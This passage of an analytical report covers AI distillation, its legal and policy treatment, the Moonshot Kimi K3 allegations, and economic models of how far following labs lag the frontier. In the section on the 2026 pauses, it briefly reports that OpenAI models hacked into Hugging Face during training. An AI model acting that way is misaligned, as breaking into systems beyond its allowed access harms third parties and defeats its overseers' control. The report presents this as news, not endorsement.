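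*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead proposes rewriting the finished reasoning to disrupt a student's training while keeping the content for human readers. All of these methods may offer only temporary protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the protection weakens once the student gets further training, at least in small models. For now, hiding the reasoning is simpler, and a company that hides it has little need to alter it.

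### What the law covers

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks such terms, or sue for breach of contract, but a lawsuit against a developer in China would be slow and the judgment hard to enforce.

Sokhansanj argues that other laws don't apply well to distillation. Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation doesn't copy, and American law doesn't recognise an AI system as the author of its answers. Distillation doesn't in itself copy a patented method. A trade secret has to be secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers.

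The trade-secret claim would be stronger if a distiller obtained complete hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of that when he wrote in July. In September Anthropic alleged that Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had done this, so a lawsuit might now stand a better chance than he thought.

He considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, more promising. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate that law, but using false identities to regain access after a company has cut it off might be. The violation would then be the way a developer got the answers, not training on them.

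### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the administration promised a crackdown, according to NPR's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber-security agency named six Chinese companies that they said had mined American models since 2024. Most of the stronger measures are still proposals.

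| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Make the government identify Chinese and Russian distillers and consider sanctions | Through a House committee in April, not law by mid-November |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bar the Department of Defense from using listed Chinese models and models derived from them | Proposal in mid-October |
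| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, over distillation. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that the leading labs' own defences might make government action less urgent.

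Being on the blacklist doesn't necessarily stop a developer from distilling. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, for other reasons, yet Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to the company in June and July 2026. Sanctions could do more harm by cutting a developer off from chips, cloud services or foreign customers. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports H.R. 8283 because she thinks it would give American companies more time to make their models safe. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to be better at punishing distillation than preventing it.

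### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions.

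A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on Claude's answers, because a model can benefit from both.

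The dates make it unlikely that Fable played a large part in K3's training. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch, and the American government withdrew the model for some of that time over security concerns. One pseudonymous commentator claims that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May. Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers late in post-training, since a round of fine-tuning can take days or less. But it can't have pre-trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on those answers and then finished the rest of the work in 37 days.

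Later evidence supports a broader charge better than it supports the one Kratsios made. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers activity up to August, mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. This may well be the case in Infobae's account of the report, which says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills and gave up. Infobae also says that Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, mostly to Opus. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked an attempt to extract its models' reasoning partly to people associated with Moonshot.

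If these accounts are accurate, Moonshot probably trained on American models' answers, but the accounts don't establish that K3 learned much from Fable. The government may have other evidence, but it doesn't seem to have published any.

### Theft or ordinary practice?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, accuses Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". On this view, a leader pays for research, and a follower gets much of the benefit for the price of querying the leader's model. The follower can then undercut the leader's prices, leaving the leader less money to develop its next model. Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards, so dangerous skills could spread without those protections.

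Defenders of distillation reply that everyone does it. Elon Musk testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and Kratsios himself accepts that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open models. Sokhansanj points out that the leading labs trained on other people's text and built on free software and published research. If they could then stop others from learning from them, a few companies would gain even more control over AI.

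The two sides are partly arguing about different things. It is hard to defend using false identities as ordinary practice, or sending customers' questions to another company without telling them, which Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing. But those objections would disappear if a follower bought the same answers openly. The two sides would still disagree about whether a developer should control what others learn from text it has sold, and the leaders' own use of other people's writing makes it awkward for them to claim that control.

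The argument about safeguards is stronger. The Decoder reports that tests by the British and American institutes found that K3 helped with cyber attacks without refusing. Claude's public version blocks such requests, so the result shows that K3's developer didn't add comparable safeguards. But a follower that never distilled anything could also leave them out, so the argument isn't specific to distillation.

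### What a follower can do within the rules

A public or multinational project can't rely on fraudulent accounts, so it has fewer teacher models than the Chinese laboratories are said to have used. It can distil its own models, for example by training specialist models and combining them as DeepSeek did for V4, but it needs strong models first.

The easiest outside models to distil are open-weight ones with permissive licences. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to distil it. But even the best open-weight models are several months behind the frontier, so a project that relies on one needs its own reinforcement learning to get closer than that.

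Politics could narrow the choice of models to distil from. Under the Senate's defence bill, a model counts as a derivative if it was substantially distilled from a listed Chinese model. A project that distilled Kimi or GLM could then lose the Department of Defense as a customer, even if the licence allowed distillation. The House committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

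The third option is to negotiate with a leading lab. R1's fine-tuning dataset was an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $320,000 at Fable's list price. That is cheap, so a deal would depend on what the lab wanted in return for helping a competitor. A government could offer something a start-up can't, such as a large contract or access to power and data centres. It should ask for the hidden reasoning and the right to train on it, since ordinary access includes neither.

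Without such an agreement, even everyday use of a closed model can be a problem. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would limit Fable 5's help with some work on building frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a public laboratory training a rival model could easily be among the users affected.

### Weeks or months?

Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) predicted in July that the United States would fail to stop distillation. Anthropic's October figures suggest that a determined company can at least make it much harder, although Anthropic doesn't know how long its safeguards will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

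Cutting extracted reasoning by 90–99% removes a smaller share of the benefit. If the exchanges in the summer campaigns had fallen by 99%, about 1.9 million would have remained. That is more than twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models, and s1 needed only a thousand. Long agentic tasks probably need far more data, so blocking should reduce the benefit most for those tasks.

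The fixed-lag formula gives a rough upper limit on how much stopping distillation could increase a follower's lag, using Epoch AI's guess that distillation cuts a follower's compute needs several-fold. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a follower that lost that entire saving and couldn't get more chips would fall further behind by the following amounts.

| Compute saving lost | Added lag if methods improve threefold a year | Added lag if they improve tenfold |
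|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Threefold | 4.9 months | 3.4 months |
| Fivefold | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |

The lag would increase only once, because the follower would lose a fixed factor rather than one that recurs every year. The real loss should also be smaller, since open-weight models would still be available as teachers. If they halved the added lag, losing a threefold saving would set the follower back about two months. Interconnects gives another reason to expect a low figure, which is that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, so a lab has to do research before it can use them.

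The first direct evidence comes from an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, who said Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, which suggests a delay of a month or so. New American limits on overseas computing later threatened to push the release into 2027. Moonshot faces a much longer possible delay, with the gap between major releases forecast to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing.

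Effectively blocking distillation would therefore probably add one to three months to the strongest Chinese labs' lag. The added delay would be longer only if every leading lab blocked them and the open-weight teacher models also fell behind. A weaker lab without its own reasoning data could lose more time.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow the updates between flagship models, because those updates depend on post-training, while limits on computing power would slow the flagships themselves. The evidence so far is mixed. Z.ai released one such update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, about three months after GLM-5.3, which had come about two months after GLM-5.2.

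## What would make the lag hold steady, shrink or grow?

Blocking distillation slows a follower's learning, but the lag also depends on how fast the leaders advance. Economists have studied the same problem in countries and firms that adopt technology developed by others. One of their simplest models shows how a lag can settle at a steady number of months, and why that number can be misleading.

### A model of catching up

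Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed two models of how new techniques spread. In the first, the technology in use is simply the best technology of some years earlier, and better-educated managers shorten the delay. They weren't satisfied with this, partly because the delay didn't depend on how much a firm could gain from the new techniques. In their second model, a follower improves faster the further behind it is:

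dA/dt = φ(T − A)

T is the level of the frontier, A is the follower's level, and φ is the absorption rate, which sets how quickly the follower closes a given gap. For an AI developer, φ would depend on its researchers, the chips it has for experiments, and its access to the leaders' methods and outputs.

If the frontier grows at a steady rate λ, the relative gap (T − A)/A settles at λ/φ. A larger gap makes the follower grow faster than the leader, so the gap shrinks, and a smaller one makes it grow more slowly. Any follower with a positive φ therefore ends up growing exactly as fast as the leader, but it never catches up while the leader keeps moving. In time, the lag is

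L = ln(1 + λ/φ) / λ.

The table is an illustration made for this report, not a result from Nelson and Phelps. T and A are in units of effective compute. With the growth rates used earlier in the compute formula (fivefold a year for compute and threefold for methods), λ is ln 15, or about 2.7 a year.

| Case | λ | φ | Lag | Leader's level divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.7 | 0.94 | 6.0 months | 3.9 |
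| Follower absorbs half as fast | 2.7 | 0.47 | 8.5 months | 6.7 |
| Frontier grows at twice the rate | 5.4 | 0.94 | 4.2 months | 6.7 |
| Frontier grows at three times the rate | 8.1 | 0.94 | 3.4 months | 9.6 |
| Frontier grows at half the rate | 1.35 | 0.94 | 7.9 months | 2.4 |

Slower absorption and a faster frontier have the same negative effect on the follower's relative ability, but slower absorption lengthens the lag while a faster frontier shortens it. The gap in ability can therefore widen even when the lag in months holds steady or falls. On the ECI, the frontier gains 14 points a year, so a six-month lag is a gap of seven points. If the frontier gained 28 points a year and the lag fell to 4.2 months, the gap would be about ten points.

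### When a follower loses touch

The model favors followers because it assumes that if the frontier grows twice as fast, a follower can double its own growth rate to keep up, just because there is more to copy. A real laboratory may not have the people or chips to absorb ideas that quickly.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the Nelson–Phelps model with one in which very distant technology is harder to adopt. The follower's growth rate becomes

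g + c(1 − A/T),

where g is the growth from its own innovation and c measures how well it absorbs the leader's. However far behind it is, the follower can't grow faster than g + c. If the leader does, the gap widens forever.

In the same example, if g is zero and c is chosen so that the lag again starts at six months, the follower's maximum growth rate is 3.64 a year, only 35% above the frontier's current rate. If the frontier's rate then doubles to 5.4, the lag falls to 5.3 months over the first five months or so, because the follower speeds up slightly while still passing levels the leader reached at the old pace. A year after that low, the lag is 9.5 months and rising, so an analyst who looked only at the first few months would report that the follower was catching up and miss the later rise.

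Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the version with a limit fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. This wasn't an independent test, because they had estimated the threshold from the same countries. The growth of countries over 35 years is also a loose guide to the progress of AI laboratories over two years. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a wider gap will always make a follower improve faster.

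The threshold also rose to 1.95 years by 1995, because Americans had more schooling by then. So a follower can fall below the minimum even if its own schooling doesn't decline.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that help with AI research could speed up progress at the laboratories that have them. If a laboratory's rate of progress depends only on how capable its own models are, the follower repeats the leader's path with the same delay. A six-month lag then stays at six months as both accelerate, although the gap in capability keeps widening.

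Suppose the leader's progress doubles in speed when its models reach a certain level, but the follower's progress does not speed up when its models reach that level. The measured lag would stay the same for the first six months and then grow by six months every year, so published estimates would show the change half a year late.

A follower could miss the boost if the leader's research tools also rely on private data and software, or if the follower can't run enough copies of its own model. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A follower with a tenth of the compute could run only about 3,000 equally demanding agents. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks research automation could widen the gap between companies with a lot of compute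 and those with little, even if the ratio between their budgets stays the same.

However, some followers may get help with their research early by buying access to a leader's public model that is better than their own. Followers' own models are also becoming useful for research. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write efficient low-level programs for AI chips. Researchers need such programs to try out new designs without wasting chip time.

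### How strong is the effect so far?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. By August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

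Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because Anthropic used its own product to assess that product's work, the result may be biased in Claude's favor. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming each task takes equally long.

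Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but did not claim that the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The speed-up is limited partly because other steps become bottlenecks. Claude writes code so quickly that human review now holds up the work at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

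*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates when such a loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 ECI points. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself only if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, but the actual figure is almost unknown.

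Cunningham and colleagues compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold increase in productivity is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true effect even further below 15%.

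A loop below the threshold still amplifies a laboratory's gains from other sources. At 9%, each point gained eventually brings another 0.56 points through better research, those bring a further 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. If research speed really only doubled, the total is about 1.4. These totals extend the published calculation and have the same weaknesses.

The 15% threshold could be far off. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing different models, so it may include some of the benefit of newer methods. The fixed-recipe estimate by Ho and colleagues, about nine points for ten times the compute, would raise the threshold to about 26%. But AI's contribution is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

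The ECI has so far not started to rise faster, as it should have if research automation had already sped up the frontier a great deal. The straight line that Epoch AI fitted to frontier models since September 2024 gives 165.3 for 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 167, which is about six weeks ahead of the line but well within the margin of error. Research takes months to affect a released model, though, so an acceleration that began in the summer might not show in the ECI yet.

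scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, even though the Americans had better models to help with research. Chinese labs may have focused on the tests in that index, so this is weak evidence that they benefited as much from AI tools.

The loop could still get much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In the Nelson–Phelps example, that speedup would cut the lag to 3.4 months and leave the leader with almost ten times the follower's effective compute.

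### Would limited compute help followers?

AI agents doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If experiments are the bottleneck, thousands of extra agents will mostly wait for results, and the leader's progress will depend on its compute, as it does now. A follower whose compute stays at a constant fraction of the leader's could then keep its lag steady. But if clever agents can get the same results from fewer experiments, the leader could accelerate much more.

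Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, using changes in the relative cost of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as much of either.

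Compute could also limit how much a lab gains from an algorithm once it has one. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is now algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so capability stops at T² unless compute grows. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would stop at a hundredth of the leader's level, even if it knew every algorithm. If algorithms worked equally well at every scale, it would be at a tenth. A compute bottleneck could therefore slow the leader and still leave a poor follower further behind.

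The real world is probably less extreme. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If so, a follower short of chips has good reason to look for different methods.

Automation may also improve only some parts of AI development. If the programs that run on the chips are already at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. The leader would extend its lead until it reached that limit, and a follower that reached the same limit later would eliminate that extra lead. The leader's gains could come first in work that a program can check, such as optimising code, so the gap might widen in coding, where followers are now strongest, before it widens elsewhere.

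Sales can also reinforce a lead, because a better model brings in revenue that buys more chips for the next one. A follower that sells a weaker model cheaply has less to reinvest, unless a government or patient investor makes up the difference.

### What the pauses of 2026 could change

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy lasted two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped more of the work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

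If a follower keeps working at its old speed, a pause by all the leaders eventually shortens its lag by the length of the pause. For a follower six months behind, the backward-looking lag (the time since the leaders reached its current ability) wouldn't change for the first six months, although the gap in ability would start shrinking immediately. A two-week pause is also too short to detect when analysts can measure lags only to within a month or two, and the companies didn't all stop at once.

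The gain might not last either. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the follower improves only by absorbing what the leader has done, so it slows as it gets closer. When the leader resumes, the old gap returns. With the starting values in the table, half of the follower's gain in relative level disappears within about 2.3 months. A follower that makes more of its own discoveries would keep more of the gain.

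Shelving a release holds back the public frontier, but the developer's staff can keep using the model and improving the methods behind it. As with restricted models, followers may appear to catch up while the true gap stays the same. Even a pause in training doesn't stop researchers from analysing old experiments or planning new ones.

An agreement to slow down could shrink or lengthen the lag, depending on who joined it. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a broader industry slowdown, while President Trump rejected new rules. If American labs halved their speed and Chinese labs didn't, the Chinese labs would soon catch up. If everyone halved their speed, the gap in ability would stay the same, but each step would take twice as long, so a six-month lag would become twelve months.

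Routine safety work slows the leaders much less. Reuters reports that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. A follower that put the same share into training instead would gain only about eight days by the compute formula. The true slowdown is larger, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

### Slower progress and saturated tests

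Diminishing returns at the frontier would help followers, though a lag measured in months might not show it. In the table, halving the frontier's growth rate lengthens the lag from six months to almost eight but cuts the leader's advantage from 3.9 times to 2.4 times. If the frontier stopped altogether, the follower would get closer and closer to it. A slowdown would therefore help a project that only needs a model nearly as good as the best one, even if the project's published lag gets longer.

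The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic has outlined, including one in which AI progress levels off, perhaps because energy or chips run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening yet. The ECI also shows no flattening, but a shortage of power or money could still stall progress without first showing up in test scores.

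Saturated tests can make followers seem to catch up when the gap in capability hasn't changed. Take two models ten ECI points apart and a test with a slope of 0.1. If the weaker model's ECI score equals the test's difficulty, the models should score 50% and 73%. Once both have improved by 40 points, they should score 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap on the test has shrunk from 23 percentage points to about one, although the models are still ten ECI points apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests intended to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

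Rankings based on votes have a milder version of this problem, because voters may not notice a difference between two good answers to an ordinary question. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on Arena and DeepSeek's scored 1,424. Under the usual rating formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. Even so, Stanford HAI found that the lead of closed models over open-weight ones on Arena had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. The percentages mean little by themselves, since the scale has no natural zero, but the direction of change is the same as in the private tests.

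### A new paradigm can help or hurt

The shift to reasoning models in 2024 is the best recent example of a change in how developers build AI. The frontier began to advance more than twice as fast, but at first DeepSeek benefited too. Its reasoning model, R1, scored about two ECI points more than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released five weeks later. GPT-4.5 was a large model and one of OpenAI's strongest without reasoning training.

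A new paradigm can help followers because the leaders haven't yet put much compute into it. R1's reinforcement learning used so little compute that having ten times less of it hardly mattered. That advantage faded once OpenAI had put more compute into the method. A new paradigm can also hurt a follower that reacts slowly, as happened with Llama 4.

Reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change on the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and found a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizons in October. Developers were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning in general. The April date suggests that leaders may be well into a new approach before followers can see it in a product.

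The next advance could be harder to copy. Cunningham and colleagues mention algorithms that learn from very few examples and update a model's weights while people use it. If such a method worked in small experiments, followers could probably reproduce it quickly, as DeepSeek did with reasoning. If it depended on huge training runs or on data from millions of users, knowing that it worked would help them little.
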